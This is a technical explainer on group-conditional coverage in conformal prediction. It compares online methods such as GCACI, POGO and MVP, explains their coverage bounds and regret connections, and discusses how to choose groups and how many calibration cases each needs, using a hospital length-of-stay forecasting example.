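|---|---|---|
| None | T^0.544 | T^(2/3 − ε), for a very small ε |
| A fixed number, defined by the case alone | As without groups | As without groups |
| About log³ T, defined by the case alone | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Three, which may depend on the prediction | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |

The second row follows from running a separate forecaster for each combination of groups. Ten groups could require 1,024 forecasters, but that number doesn't grow with T.

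In the proof for three groups, each case reveals the true probability x, and the values of x are spread over a grid of about T^(1/3) points. The first group contains the rounds where the prediction is clearly above x, the second those where it is clearly below, and the third those where it is about right. If the forecaster often deviates from x, errors accumulate in one of the first two groups. If it rarely deviates, it has to use the whole grid of predictions, and random variation in the third group adds up to T^(2/3).

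These bounds don't contradict MVP's guarantee. With a fixed number of buckets m, errors of order √n in each bucket total at most about √(mT), which is far below T^(2/3) for long runs. But this total counts errors per bucket, so errors at different thresholds within a bucket can cancel. Gupta and colleagues made a related point about earlier lower bounds, which apply to the sum of errors, whereas their own guarantee applies to the worst pair.

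The theorems are also about probabilities, so they don't automatically apply to coverage. The known upper bounds do match. If coverage changes gradually with the threshold, the 2025 algorithm by Hu and colleagues achieves a coverage error of about T^(2/3), summed over thresholds. A matching lower bound seems plausible. An adversary could choose scores so that a threshold of q has a coverage of 0.9 + (q − x) when q is near x. The coverage error would then behave much like the prediction error in the proof above. This argument is only a sketch, and the 2026 theorems don't include it.

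The answer also depends on how one measures error. Hu and colleagues (2026) measure how much lower the loss could have been if the forecaster had consistently replaced each predicted value with a better one. By this measure, a forecaster can achieve an error of about √T for quantiles without any smoothness assumption. For the median, this is the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. But a low loss doesn't guarantee the right coverage. If all errors are between 9.00 and 9.01 days, a threshold of 9.02 covers every patient instead of 90%, even though its pinball loss is at most 0.002 days per patient.

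Smooth calibration is more lenient because it treats nearby predictions as similar. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proved that its optimal rate for probabilities is also √T. For coverage, the clearest optimality result is still the 1/√n rate of Bairaktari and colleagues, which requires exchangeable data.

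## What do gradient-based online methods guarantee for groups?

MVP controls coverage for every combination of group and threshold bucket, so each combination needs many rounds before its coverage settles. A hospital that only wants 90% coverage within each group can use a simpler method. Ramalingam and colleagues extended ACI by giving each group its own adjustable number, calling the method group-conditional ACI (GCACI). Angelopoulos and colleagues independently developed the same idea in their work on gradient equilibrium, the condition that the average slope of the losses goes to zero.

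### Group-conditional ACI

Each group j on the hospital's list has a parameter θ(j), which starts at 0. In round t:

1. A patient arrives. Her threshold q(t) is the sum of the parameters of her groups.
2. Her outcome arrives, and the system records e(t) = 1 for a miss and e(t) = 0 otherwise.
3. The parameter of each of her groups changes by η(e(t) − α). The other parameters stay the same.

The threshold has the same form as in BatchGCP, but the hospital updates the coefficients after every patient instead of fitting them once. Step 3 is a gradient step on the pinball loss. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.5 days, a miss raises the coefficient for each of the patient's groups by 0.45 days. If she belongs to three groups, the miss raises the threshold for patients in the same three groups by 1.35 days.

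Since θ(j) moves only when a member of group j arrives, adding up its changes over T rounds gives

θ(j) = η × (misses in group j − α × T(j)),

where T(j) is the number of rounds in the group. Dividing by ηT(j) gives

|share of misses in group j − α| = |θ(j)| / (ηT(j)).

This is ACI's telescoping sum, restricted to one group's rounds. It holds for every sequence and any overlap between groups. A group's coverage therefore converges to the target exactly when its parameter grows more slowly than its number of rounds.

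In an earlier example, every tenth patient was hard and had an error of 25 days, while the others had errors of 1 day. With η = 0.25, ACI covered 90% of all patients and none of the hard ones. Suppose the hospital now runs GCACI with two groups, all patients and hard patients, and starts the first parameter at 1.2 days as before. Each missed hard patient raises the hard group's parameter by 0.225 days. After 107 misses, the threshold for hard patients reaches 25.05 days and the sets begin to cover them. From then on, coverage is 90% for both easy and hard patients.

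However, the 107 early misses still count toward the miss rate. The hard group's parameter settles near 24 days, so by the identity the group has about 24/0.25 = 96 more misses than it should. After 1,000 hard patients, its miss rate is still almost 20%. A step of 2.5 days would cut the early misses to about 11, but the thresholds would fluctuate ten times as much.

The identity extends beyond gradient descent to follow-the-regularised-leader algorithms. These choose the parameters that minimise the sum of linear approximations to the past losses and a penalty R(θ) that discourages extreme values. At the minimum, the penalty's slope in θ(j) balances the group's excess misses. The group's coverage error is therefore the size of that slope divided by T(j). GCACI uses the penalty |θ|²/(2η), whose slope is θ(j)/η.

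### How large can the parameters get?

If the groups are disjoint, GCACI is equivalent to running a separate copy of ACI for each group. ACI's bound then applies to each group's own rounds, so for scores between 0 and B, group j's coverage error is at most (B + η)/(ηT(j)).

With overlapping groups, a reasonable threshold can be the sum of very unreasonable parameters. A patient in two groups with parameters of 1,000 and −995 days has a threshold of 5 days. Ramalingam and colleagues ruled out the worst of this by tracking the sum of the squared parameters:

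1. After a miss, every parameter of the patient's groups rises by η(1 − α). The sum of squares changes by 2η(1 − α)q(t) plus at most η²(1 − α)²k, where k is the number of groups. A miss is possible only if q(t) is below B, so the first term is less than 2η(1 − α)B.
2. After a covered case, the parameters fall by ηα. The sum changes by −2ηαq(t) plus at most η²α²k. Coverage is possible only if q(t) is at least 0, so the first term can't be positive.
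3. For α below 1/2, the sum after T rounds is therefore at most T × [2η(1 − α)B + η²(1 − α)²k].

No parameter can be larger than the square root of this sum, so a group's coverage error is at most

√(T × [k(1 − α)² + 2(1 − α)B/η]) / T(j).

If a group makes up a fixed share of the rounds, the bound shrinks like 1/√T. For 20 groups, errors of up to 30 days, and a group with 1,000 of 10,000 patients, the bound is 111 percentage points at η = 0.5, which guarantees nothing. Even at η = 30, it is 42 points.

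Angelopoulos and colleagues explain why this style of proof can't give a better bound. With two or more parameters, every gradient step can be perpendicular to the current parameter vector. Each step then adds a fixed amount to the squared distance from the origin, so the parameters spiral outwards at a rate of exactly √T. Their example uses abstract gradients, so it doesn't show that patients and groups can produce such a spiral.

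Fractional membership can make the parameter grow like √T. A patient with a 30% chance of undiagnosed diabetes might count as 0.3 of a member of the diabetic group. The group's contribution to her threshold and her contributions to the update and the group's size are then all multiplied by 0.3. Ramalingam and colleagues take one group, a step size of 1 and a score that always equals its maximum of 1. Membership in round t is 1/(2√(t − 1)), starting from the second round. With a 90% coverage target, the parameter reaches about 89 after 10,000 rounds, but membership has fallen to 0.005, so the threshold is only about 0.45. Every round is a miss, so the group's coverage stays at 0%. The group's size, measured by total membership, also grows only like √T and is about 99 after those 10,000 rounds.

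For ordinary yes-or-no groups, they conjecture that the parameters grow much more slowly, perhaps with a limit that depends only on the number of groups. The case of two overlapping groups can be checked directly. If θ(1) is far above θ(2), only a patient in exactly one group can widen the gap, because a patient in both moves the parameters together. A patient in group 1 alone widens it if her prediction set misses her outcome, which requires θ(1) to be below B. A patient in group 2 alone widens it if her set covers her outcome, which requires θ(2) to be at least 0. Working through these cases shows that neither parameter can exceed 1.5B + 2η in absolute value, however long the run. With B = 30 and η = 0.5, the coverage error is then at most 92/T(j).

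The general conjecture seems to be still open, since in November 2026 Bharti and colleagues listed only the √T bound for GCACI. Lyu and Cheung (2026), in *Normalization is Enough*, modify the method and get a bound that doesn't depend on T. They set the threshold to the average of the parameters of a patient's groups instead of their sum, so a patient whose three groups have parameters of 4, 5 and 6 days gets a threshold of 5 days rather than 15. The excess misses in a group are then at most of order 2^k(1 + 1/η) for scores between 0 and 1. This bound is an improvement for a few groups, but Bharti and colleagues calculate that with 25 groups it is smaller than the √T bound only after about 45 trillion rounds.

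Results in practice are better than these bounds guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied similar updates to predictions of hospital length of stay from Boston intensive care records, aiming to remove average forecast error rather than control coverage. The average error went to zero within every ethnic group and every marital status. Their theory for overlapping groups adds a penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero, but this experiment worked without one.

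### Why low regret is not enough

Online learning theory usually judges an algorithm by its regret, so it would be convenient if low regret implied good coverage. External regret compares the thresholds an algorithm used with the best single threshold in hindsight:

external regret = total pinball loss of q(1), …, q(T) − lowest total pinball loss of any fixed threshold.

An algorithm has no regret if this difference, divided by T, is at most zero in the limit. If cases are independent draws from one distribution and the algorithm doesn't use the patient's record, low external regret implies marginal coverage under mild conditions on the scores, because the thresholds can't depend on which patient comes next. Group methods have to use the record, and for them the implication fails even for independent draws.

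This hospital example adapts a counterexample from Ramalingam and colleagues. Half the patients are planned admissions, whose error is always 5 days, and half are emergencies, whose error is always 15 days. An algorithm sets the threshold at 4.5 days for planned patients and 14.5 days for emergencies. For a 90% target, each miss by half a day has a loss of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The best fixed threshold is 15 days, which has a loss of 0 for emergencies and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for planned patients, or 0.5 on average. The algorithm has a lower loss than any fixed threshold, so its regret is negative even though it covers none of the patients.

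Requiring low regret in each group would reveal this algorithm's problem if planned patients and emergencies were listed as separate groups. But the same problem can occur within any listed group that mixes patients with different errors.

Swap regret is a stricter measure. It compares the algorithm with the best rule φ that replaces each threshold value by another:

swap regret = total loss of q(1), …, q(T) − lowest total loss of φ(q(1)), …, φ(q(T)) over all rules φ.

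In the example, φ can replace 4.5 with 5 and 14.5 with 15, which reduces the loss to zero. The swap regret is therefore 0.45 per patient.

Ramalingam and colleagues proved that low swap regret is equivalent to threshold-calibrated coverage when the scores are smooth enough. Over the rounds in which the algorithm used a threshold v, the pinball loss is lowest at the 90% quantile of the scores in those rounds. If replacing v would hardly reduce the loss, v must be close to that quantile, so about 90% of the scores are at most v. Conversely, if coverage at v is close to 90%, v is close to the quantile and the regret is small.

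The smoothness condition must rule out scores that are too sparse or too concentrated near the quantile. If they are too sparse, v can be far from the quantile with little increase in loss. If they are too concentrated, a tiny shift in v changes coverage a lot.

For scores spread evenly from 0 to 20 days, a threshold that is 2 days off has a coverage error of 10 percentage points and adds 0.1 to the average pinball loss. At a coverage error of 1 point, the extra loss is only 0.001, because it is proportional to the square of the threshold's error. Small differences in average loss can therefore correspond to noticeable differences in coverage.

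Low swap regret within every listed group is likewise equivalent to multivalid coverage, so existing algorithms for group-conditional swap regret are an alternative to MVP.

GCACI's coverage converges with a constant step size, even though the standard regret bound for gradient descent is vacuous in that case, so its guarantee doesn't come from regret. Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026), in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*, placed this kind of guarantee within Blackwell's 1956 framework, in which a player receives a list of payoffs in each round and tries to bring their averages into a target set, whatever the opponent does. For group coverage, the list has one entry per group, equal to e(t) − α if the patient belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and the target is an average of zero in every entry.

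Angelopoulos and colleagues note that gradient descent can achieve gradient equilibrium and low regret together if its steps shrink over time.

### POGO: betting instead of a step size

GCACI's step size is hard to choose in advance, because a step that suits a quiet year may be far too small in an epidemic. POGO (Portfolios for Online Group Conformal), which Bharti and colleagues introduced in 2026, has no step size. It extends Liu and colleagues' betting method from a single threshold to overlapping groups.

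Each group has an imaginary gambler with a starting wealth of 1/k, who bets on whether the group's next patient will be a miss. The odds are fair if misses have probability α. Suppose a group has had n patients so far, m of them misses:

1. The gambler estimates the miss rate as λ = (m + 1/2)/(n + 1).
2. The betting fraction is β = (λ − α)/(α(1 − α)). It is positive, a bet on a miss, if misses have been too common.
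3. The group's parameter is θ = β × wealth, and a patient's threshold is again the sum of her groups' parameters.
4. After the outcome, the gamblers for her groups multiply their wealth by 1 + β(e(t) − α).

With one group, α = 0.1 and scores in days, the first threshold is 4.4 days. If the set covers the first patient, the threshold falls to 0.9 days. If the set misses her, the threshold rises to 36 days, because the gambler is now richer and more confident. After many patients, a single miss changes the threshold much less.

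The coverage guarantee follows from a limit on the gamblers' combined wealth:

1. In each round, total wealth changes by q(t) × (e(t) − α), because the bets of the patient's gamblers add up to her threshold.
2. A miss means that q(t) was below B, so total wealth grows by less than (1 − α)B. A covered case means that q(t) was at least 0, so total wealth doesn't grow.
3. Total wealth after T rounds is therefore at most 1 + (1 − α)BT. No gambler's wealth can be negative, so none can have more than this.
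4. If a group's miss rate differed from α by d over n patients, its gambler would have wealth of about exp(nd²/(2α(1 − α))), ignoring smaller factors. Since wealth can grow only linearly with T, d can be at most of order √(α ln(kT)/n).

The full bound on a group's coverage error is [U + √(2T(j)α(1 − α)U)] / T(j), where

U = ln(1 + (1 − α)B(T + 1)) + ½ ln(π(T + 1)) + ln k.

For the group with 1,000 of 10,000 patients, this gives a bound of 8 percentage points, compared with 42 for GCACI at η = 30. Measuring errors in hours instead of days would change what the starting wealth means, but would affect the bound only logarithmically. POGO's guarantee also allows scores to grow over time like a power of t, whereas the others assume a fixed upper limit.

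### Comparing the guarantees

The table shows how far a group's number of misses can be from α × T(j), for scores between 0 and 1. It leaves out constants and, for MVP, logarithms.

| Method | Step size | Limit on the difference | Coverage on target at each threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCACI | Fixed η | √(T(k + 1/η)) | Not guaranteed |
| GCACI with shrinking steps | η₀ × t^(−a), with a below 1/2 | √(kT + √k × T^(1+a)/η₀) | Not guaranteed |
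| Normalised GCACI | Fixed η | The smaller of √(kT(1 + 1/η)) and 2^k(1 + 1/η) | Not guaranteed |
| POGO | None | ln(kT) + √(αT(j) ln(kT)) | Not guaranteed |
| MVP with m buckets | Fixed η | √(kmn) for a bucket with n of the group's rounds | Yes, within each bucket |

Bharti and colleagues point out that POGO's bound shrinks more slowly than GCACI's by a factor of √(ln T). In the hospital example, if the group stays at a tenth of patients, GCACI's bound would become the smaller one only after more than 10^280 patients. The difference for rare groups matters more. GCACI's bound goes to zero only if the group's count grows faster than √T, while for POGO the count has to grow faster than ln T. After a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and ln T is about 14.

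### Experiments

Ramalingam and colleagues compared GCACI with MVP on three datasets, with a 90% target, scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and η = 1:

- Stock volatility on 5,283 trading days, with the same 20 overlapping groups and added noise that Bastani and colleagues had used to test MVP.
- Sound levels of aircraft wing sections, from a dataset of 1,503 measurements. The test sequence began with ordinary data and continued with a resampled, shifted version. The six groups contained every round, every second round, and so on up to every sixth.
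- Incomes of 52,794 people from census data, with all the Californians first and then the Pennsylvanians. The twelve groups were nine race codes, two sexes and everyone together.

GCACI's group coverage converged substantially faster than MVP's on all three, and MVP didn't fully converge for some of the smaller groups. GCACI's largest parameter stayed below a small constant throughout, so its coverage error shrank like 1/T(j) instead of at the theorem's slower rate. Larger step sizes generally brought coverage to within 1 percentage point of the target sooner, and η = 1 was usually fastest.

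This comparison measured only how quickly coverage converged, and its step of 1 equals the entire range of possible scores, which would be 30 days for the hospital. If there is one group and every patient's error is 3 days, GCACI misses the first patient, then uses thresholds of 27, 24, 21 and so on down to 0, where it misses again. Coverage is exactly 90%, but the average threshold is 13.5 days, when 3 would cover everyone. Without figures for set size, we can't conclude from the experiment that GCACI is the better method overall.

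Bharti and colleagues did measure set size, but they left out MVP because of these earlier results. Their main simulation had 50 overlapping groups and 50,000 rounds, repeated 50 times with coverage targets from 90% to 99%. The scores of two rare groups, each with about 5% of the cases, fluctuated over time without a lasting trend. Liu and colleagues' method, which targets only marginal coverage, had at most 70% coverage in some groups. All but one of the group methods came within 3 percentage points of the target in their worst group, and POGO had the narrowest intervals. Its longest run of misses in any group was within two misses of the best GCACI variant's.

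They then raised the scores of one rare group abruptly, a third of the way through. GCACI with a step of 0.01 had done well before the change but now had long runs of misses. Its overall group coverage was still adequate, while a version with shrinking steps no longer reached adequate coverage. POGO's runs of misses stayed short. When one group's scores instead grew quadratically, POGO's intervals were half as wide as those of the best GCACI variant they tried.

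POGO's advantage was smaller on real data. In tests on intensive care stays and stock prices, its intervals were slightly narrower than GCACI's, but its coverage in the worst group was 1 to 2 percentage points too low. Some GCACI variants with small step sizes did about as well. POGO's main advantage is therefore that users don't have to guess the right step size beforehand.

### Offsetting inside a group

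All of these gradient and betting methods prevent extra coverage in one group from offsetting misses in another, but they allow this offsetting within a group. Suppose emergency patients are a separate group, and the first 80 arrive during an epidemic that makes their stays much harder to predict. GCACI can miss all 80 while the group's threshold climbs from 1 to 19 days, as ACI did in the earlier example where the hard patients came first. Wide sets for later emergency patients then bring the group's coverage back to 90%.

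This can also happen in a stable population, because with a constant step size ACI's threshold doesn't converge, even on independent draws from one distribution. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves this by showing that chance eventually produces a run of misses long enough to push the threshold up to the largest possible score, and a run of covered cases long enough to push it down to the bottom of the range. When groups are disjoint, GCACI runs ACI separately in each one, so the threshold doesn't converge in any group.

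Multivalid coverage wouldn't rule out the epidemic example. With η = 0.25, a miss raises the threshold by 0.225 days and a covered case lowers it by 0.025. Raising the threshold from 6 to 12 days therefore takes about 27 misses, and lowering it back takes 240 covered cases, so coverage in that range is 90%. The same holds in other ranges. The shortfall would show up only if the hospital listed patients admitted during the epidemic as a separate group.

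Multivalid coverage does prevent high coverage at some thresholds from making up for low coverage at others. In the example with a step of 30 days, coverage was 100% at thresholds of 3 days or more and 0% at a threshold of 0, and GCACI's guarantee allows this inside any group. The hospital can protect against this with MVP or an algorithm with low swap regret in each group, but it has to wait for enough patients at each threshold as well as in each group.

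## Which groups should the guarantee cover?

Group methods take the list of groups as given, so coverage can still fail for a group that isn't on it, as it did for the epidemic patients in the earlier example. The table shows the main ways to define groups in advance.

| Basis for the groups | Protects against | Who names them | Where a failure can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic attributes | Misses that fall on one kind of person | The hospital or a regulator | In a combination of attributes |
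| Operating conditions, such as ward or night shift | A setting that the model handles badly | Staff who know how the work is done | In a condition that nobody records |
| Time windows | Wide sets that offset misses from another period | Whoever runs the system | In a short crisis inside a long window |
| Predicted difficulty | One threshold for easy and hard patients | The model's developers | Among patients whom the model wrongly rates as easy |
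| Set size | Full and empty sets that average out | The developers, who choose the size bands | Among easy and hard patients with equally large sets |
| Weight functions | Changes in case mix | A statistician who can describe the likely changes | In changes that the functions can't express |
| Patterns learned from data | Failures that nobody thought of | An algorithm, once someone has chosen its inputs and minimum group size | In patterns that the algorithm can't represent |

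The system's own actions can also define groups, but they raise further problems.

A group defined by a time window can meet its coverage target even when coverage is poor for part of that window. Suppose the hospital lists the 13 weeks of winter as one group, and an epidemic lasts for two of them. If admissions are equal each week, patients admitted during the epidemic make up 15% of the group. Their miss rate could reach 65% while coverage for the whole winter stays at 90%, provided the prediction sets miss no one in the other 11 weeks.

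Grouping patients by set size is also awkward, because changing a group's threshold changes the size of its sets and moves patients from one size band to another. The hospital can avoid this by grouping patients by the interval width that an earlier, fixed version of the system would have given them. With the absolute-error score, the interval width is twice the threshold, so methods that control coverage at each threshold also control it at each width.

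Weight functions generalise groups. A group gives each patient a weight of 1 or 0, while a weight function w(x) can take any value that isn't negative. The requirement becomes

(total weight of covered patients) / (total weight of all patients) = 1 − α.

Weighting each patient by w(x) gives the coverage in a population where patients with record x are w(x) times as common as they are now. A hospital that expects older patients might include the weight w(x) = age. The refitting method of Gibbs and colleagues can handle such weights. The analysis of POGO, the betting method, also allows weights between 0 and 1, though Bharti and colleagues note that its update then needs numerical integration, which takes about kT² operations in total for k groups and T rounds.

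Guarantees based on weights can also miss a shortfall in one group. Suppose a third of the patients are 20 years old, a third are 50 and a third are 80, with coverage of 95%, 80% and 95%. Average coverage is 90%. Weighted by age, it is (20 × 95 + 50 × 80 + 80 × 95)/150, which is also 90%. No combination of equal weights and age weights reveals the shortfall among the 50-year-olds.

### Combinations of attributes

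Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a population split evenly and independently by race and gender. A classifier gives a positive label only to black men and white women. Half of each gender and half of each race get a positive label, so someone who checks one attribute at a time finds nothing wrong, although no black woman gets a positive label.

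The same can happen with coverage. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, and the sets cover all black men and white women but only 80% of black women and white men, coverage is exactly 90% for each race and each gender. A combination that makes up only a tenth of both its race and its gender could have no coverage even when each race and each gender has 90%.

Checking pairs of attributes isn't always enough either. With three independent, evenly split yes-or-no attributes, coverage could be 80% for patients with an odd number of them and 100% for everyone else. Half the patients in any combination of two attributes have an odd number in total, so each of these groups has 90% coverage and passes the check.

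Kearns and colleagues also found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a 2019 follow-up in which common fairness algorithms often satisfied their constraints for single attributes but failed for combinations of them. Those results concern classification decisions. For coverage, Gao, Liu and colleagues point out in *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) that calibrating men and women separately can leave large coverage differences between them within particular occupations.

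The method reduces these differences without creating a group for every combination. Within each occupation, it raises the scores of the better-covered sex, which shrinks its prediction sets, and lowers the scores of the other. It then calibrates men and women separately again. Both sexes keep their coverage guarantee, but there is no guarantee for each sex within each occupation.

### How many cases a group needs

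The hospital could list every combination, but each one would need calibration cases. Aldirawi and Guo prove a minimum for rules that use only a group's own cases. Suppose the loss is between 0 and B, the group has n calibration cases, and a deterministic rule must keep the expected loss at or below α on all exchangeable data. If n + 1 is below B/α, the rule has to output the widest set whenever the calibration cases show no loss at any threshold:

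1. Suppose the rule sees n such cases and chooses a threshold below the maximum.
2. Imagine n + 1 cases in random order. All but one have no loss at any threshold, and the odd one has loss B unless the threshold is higher than the rule's choice.
3. With probability 1/(n + 1), the odd case is the new patient. The rule then sees n cases without loss, makes the same choice and incurs loss B.
4. The expected loss is at least B/(n + 1), which is more than α. The rule therefore can't choose anything below the maximum.

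A miss has B = 1, so a group needs at least 9 cases for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01. If the rule ignores the order of the cases and thresholds can take any value in an interval, the rule must output the widest set on every sample smaller than this, whatever the losses are.

This is a worst-case result, so narrower sets wouldn't necessarily fail on a particular hospital's data. The result also doesn't cover randomised rules, which could output full and empty sets at random.

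Nine cases are a bare minimum. With α = 0.1 and independent patients, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores, and the group's true coverage has a 13% chance of being below 80%. Small groups also make it hard to hit the target exactly. With 18 cases, the usual rule has a miss rate of 1/19, or 5.3%, because the next possible rate, 2/19, is above 10%. The group gets 94.7% coverage and wider sets than it needs. A group that makes up 1% of the population has ten cases on average in a calibration set of 1,000, but about a third of the time it has fewer than nine.

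Since m yes-or-no attributes create 2^m cells, the total grows quickly even if all the cells are equally full:

| Attributes | Cells | Calibration cases for α = 0.1 | Calibration cases for α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 72 | 792 |
| 5 | 32 | 288 | 3,168 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9,216 | 101,376 |

The number of combinations grows even faster when attributes have more than two values. In *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, Zhou and Sesia (2024) used data on nursery school applications with five sensitive attributes, which have 216 combinations. Their largest calibration sets had 2,500 cases, an average of fewer than 12 per combination. Calibrating separately for each combination produced very large prediction sets except at the largest sample sizes.

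Overlapping groups can each contain more patients than groups defined by every attribute at once. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 201 overlapping groups if we include everyone together, each value of each attribute, and each combination of values for two attributes. If the attributes are independent and evenly split, each two-attribute group contains a quarter of the patients. Coverage can still fail in groups defined by three or more attributes.

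For online methods, the number of groups can matter much less than their size. In the earlier comparison, for a group with 1,000 of the 10,000 patients, going from 20 groups to 200 adds half a percentage point to POGO's bound, which grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. GCACI's bound grows with the square root of that number, so it triples to 128 points. But if the group has 100 patients, POGO's bound is 40 points even with 20 groups. If MVP uses 40 buckets, a group of 1,000 patients averages only 25 per bucket.

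A hospital can add cases from similar patients to a small group, but the group's guarantee then depends on what those patients are like. Refitting with the new patient included uses everyone's data and still guarantees coverage in each listed group, but it doesn't remove the minimum group size. It allows at most α(n + 1) misses among the group's n + 1 members. If that is less than one, no misses are allowed, so the new patient's set has to contain every possible answer. Pooling avoids the minimum only if the hospital accepts a guarantee for the larger pool, or one with an error term that depends on how similar the groups are.

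### Learning the groups from data

*Self-Organized Conformal Prediction* (Berthier, Shokry and colleagues, 2026) groups patients by their records alone. Its algorithm places typical records, called prototypes, on a grid and divides patients into cells by assigning each one to the nearest prototype. These cells are fixed before calibration, so calibrating separately in each cell gives the usual coverage guarantee.

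Small cells give infinite thresholds, so the main version also uses calibration cases from neighbouring cells. Coverage is then guaranteed for the neighbourhood as a whole under a fixed threshold. For patients in the central cell, it is at least

1 − α − ε,

where ε measures how much the score distributions of the pooled cells differ from that of the central cell. If ε is 0.05, a 90% target guarantees only 85% there.

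Tests of the method on ten datasets used 25 regions built separately from the map. The average distance between a region's coverage and 90%, weighted by the region's share of cases, fell on all ten datasets. The average reduction was 14.8%, while prediction sets grew by 3.0%. Five of the reductions were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In one cell of a dataset on forest types, coverage rose from 83.6% to 91.4%, while the average set grew from 1.24 to 1.61 labels.

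This approach is limited when calibration data are scarce. When Berthier and colleagues cut the calibration sets of the two smallest datasets to 20 cases, 90% of predictions on one dataset and 83% on the other had infinite thresholds. Enlarging the neighbourhoods made every threshold finite, but only because each neighbourhood then included all 20 cases, so all predictions shared one threshold.

Grouping patients by their records can produce sensible groups and still miss the ones with poor coverage. Other methods look for poor coverage directly, which normally requires outcomes. If the hospital uses the same calibration cases to choose a group and set its threshold, the usual proof of coverage no longer applies.

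Zhou and Sesia found a way to reuse the cases. Their method works as follows for a new patient:

1. For each possible answer y, add the patient to the calibration set as if y were true.
2. Leave out each of the n + 1 patients in turn, calibrate on the others, and record whether the set misses the one left out.
3. For each attribute, find the value with the highest miss rate. Select the attribute with the worst such group if its miss rate is significantly above α, and otherwise select none.
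4. Calibrate on the patients who share the new patient's value of that attribute.
5. Output the union of these sets over all y, together with the ordinary conformal set.

When y is the true answer, the selection treats the new patient exactly like the others, which makes a valid proof possible. The guarantee applies to the group defined by the selected attribute, and an attribute counts as selected only if every y leads to it. Patients in other groups have no group guarantee. In a simulation with one hard-to-predict group making up 10% of cases, the method usually found the right attribute once the sample was large enough, and its prediction sets were only slightly larger than ordinary ones.

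A search over single attributes can't find the group in the example from Kearns and colleagues, because that group is defined by a combination of attributes. In *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to find such combinations by selecting the calibration cases with the lowest coverage. They set a minimum group size because the error in estimating a group's coverage grows as the group shrinks. The method then calibrates on several groups drawn from the network's output and takes the union of the resulting prediction sets.

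Xu and colleagues state a theorem that extends Zhou and Sesia's guarantee to these groups. However, their network trains on the calibration cases without the new patient, so it lacks the symmetry that protects Zhou and Sesia's method. A hospital can avoid relying on this symmetry by learning the groups on one batch of patients and calibrating on another. Any fixed rule learned from the first batch is then as valid as one written by hand, but this leaves fewer cases for calibration.

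Groups can also have soft boundaries. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) models each patient's score distribution as a mixture of a few learned distributions. It converts every score to a percentile of that patient's mixture, then runs split conformal prediction on the percentiles. This guarantees only marginal coverage. A subgroup's coverage can fall short by as much as the distribution of its percentiles differs from everyone else's.

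On hospital records grouped by race, gender and insurance, they report an average coverage gap of 0.8 percentage points for their own method, compared with 0.5 for Xu and colleagues' method and 27.1 for ordinary conformal prediction. This comparison is weak evidence about which method is best, because separate calibration for every combination of attributes had a gap of 19.7 points in the same test, even though it guarantees at least 90% coverage in each combination on average. Coverage can't exceed 90% by more than 10 points, so some groups must have fallen far short, and the guarantee doesn't explain why.

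### Equal coverage or severity-weighted targets

So far, every group has had the same coverage target. Zhou and Sesia argue that this makes a model's weaknesses visible, because groups for which the model is worse get larger prediction sets, so users can see that they should be more careful. Equal targets also keep overall coverage at 90% when the case mix changes, and nobody has to decide whose misses matter more.

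Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, ran pre-registered trials on three classification tasks, in which they randomly assigned paid volunteers to work without help or with one of three kinds of prediction set. They measured disparate impact as the largest difference between groups in how much the sets improved the volunteers' accuracy. Sets with equal coverage across groups led to a larger disparity than sets with only marginal coverage.

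Their explanation is that equal coverage requires longer lists of labels for the hard group and shorter ones for the easy group. They add that a list's length affects people's accuracy more than its coverage does. They recommend equalizing list length across the two groups instead.

This argument is good when someone has to pick one answer from a list, but much weaker for a hospital that plans beds around the upper end of an interval. Giving everyone equally wide intervals means using one threshold, which left hard patients with 20% coverage in the earlier example.

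Comparing average set sizes across groups can also mislead. Suppose women's intervals are 6 days wide in surgery and 16 in geriatrics, while men's are 8 and 18. Women have narrower intervals in both wards. But if 80% of the women are in geriatrics and 80% of the men are in surgery, the average width is 14 days for women and 10 for men. Gao and colleagues recommend reweighting both groups to a common mix of cases before comparing them.

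The argument for severity-weighted targets is that some misses do more harm than others. Failing to predict a long stay in intensive care can leave another patient without a bed, while a similar error on an ordinary ward may only be inconvenient. Aldirawi and Guo allow either a separate target for each group or a loss c(y) that depends on the true answer y that was missed. If c is 5 for every case in a group, an average loss of 0.1 corresponds to a miss rate of 2%.

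The hospital has to defend these weights, since giving a patient a low weight means officially accepting more misses for them. Weights also make small groups harder to protect. With a maximum loss of 5 and α = 0.1, a group needs at least 49 calibration cases instead of 9. Severe cases are often rare, so the groups that most need a strict target may have the least data to support it.

*FedCF* (2025) describes a compromise called Conformal Fairness, a framework that limits the difference in coverage between groups without requiring it to be zero.

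### A worked choice for the hospital

Suppose the hospital uses POGO with a 90% target to plan beds for 10,000 patients a year. Planners reserve beds up to the end of each interval, so the hospital chooses equal coverage over equal width. It considers only rules that staff can apply at admission, and asks the wards where wrong forecasts have caused trouble. This gives ten candidate groups. The last column shows the largest coverage error that POGO's guarantee allows after a year, assuming that forecast errors never exceed 30 days.

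| Candidate group | Patients a year | Guaranteed limit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 2.1 |
| Women | 5,000 | 3.1 |
| Emergency patients | 4,000 | 3.5 |
| Winter admissions | 2,500 | 4.6 |
| Aged 80 or over | 2,000 | 5.2 |
| Three or more chronic illnesses | 1,000 | 8.0 |
| Forecast stay above 10 days | 1,000 | 8.0 |
| Emergency patients aged 80 or over | 900 | 8.5 |
| The largest ethnic minority | 600 | 11.0 |
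| Emergency patients aged 80 or over from that minority | 40 | 80 |

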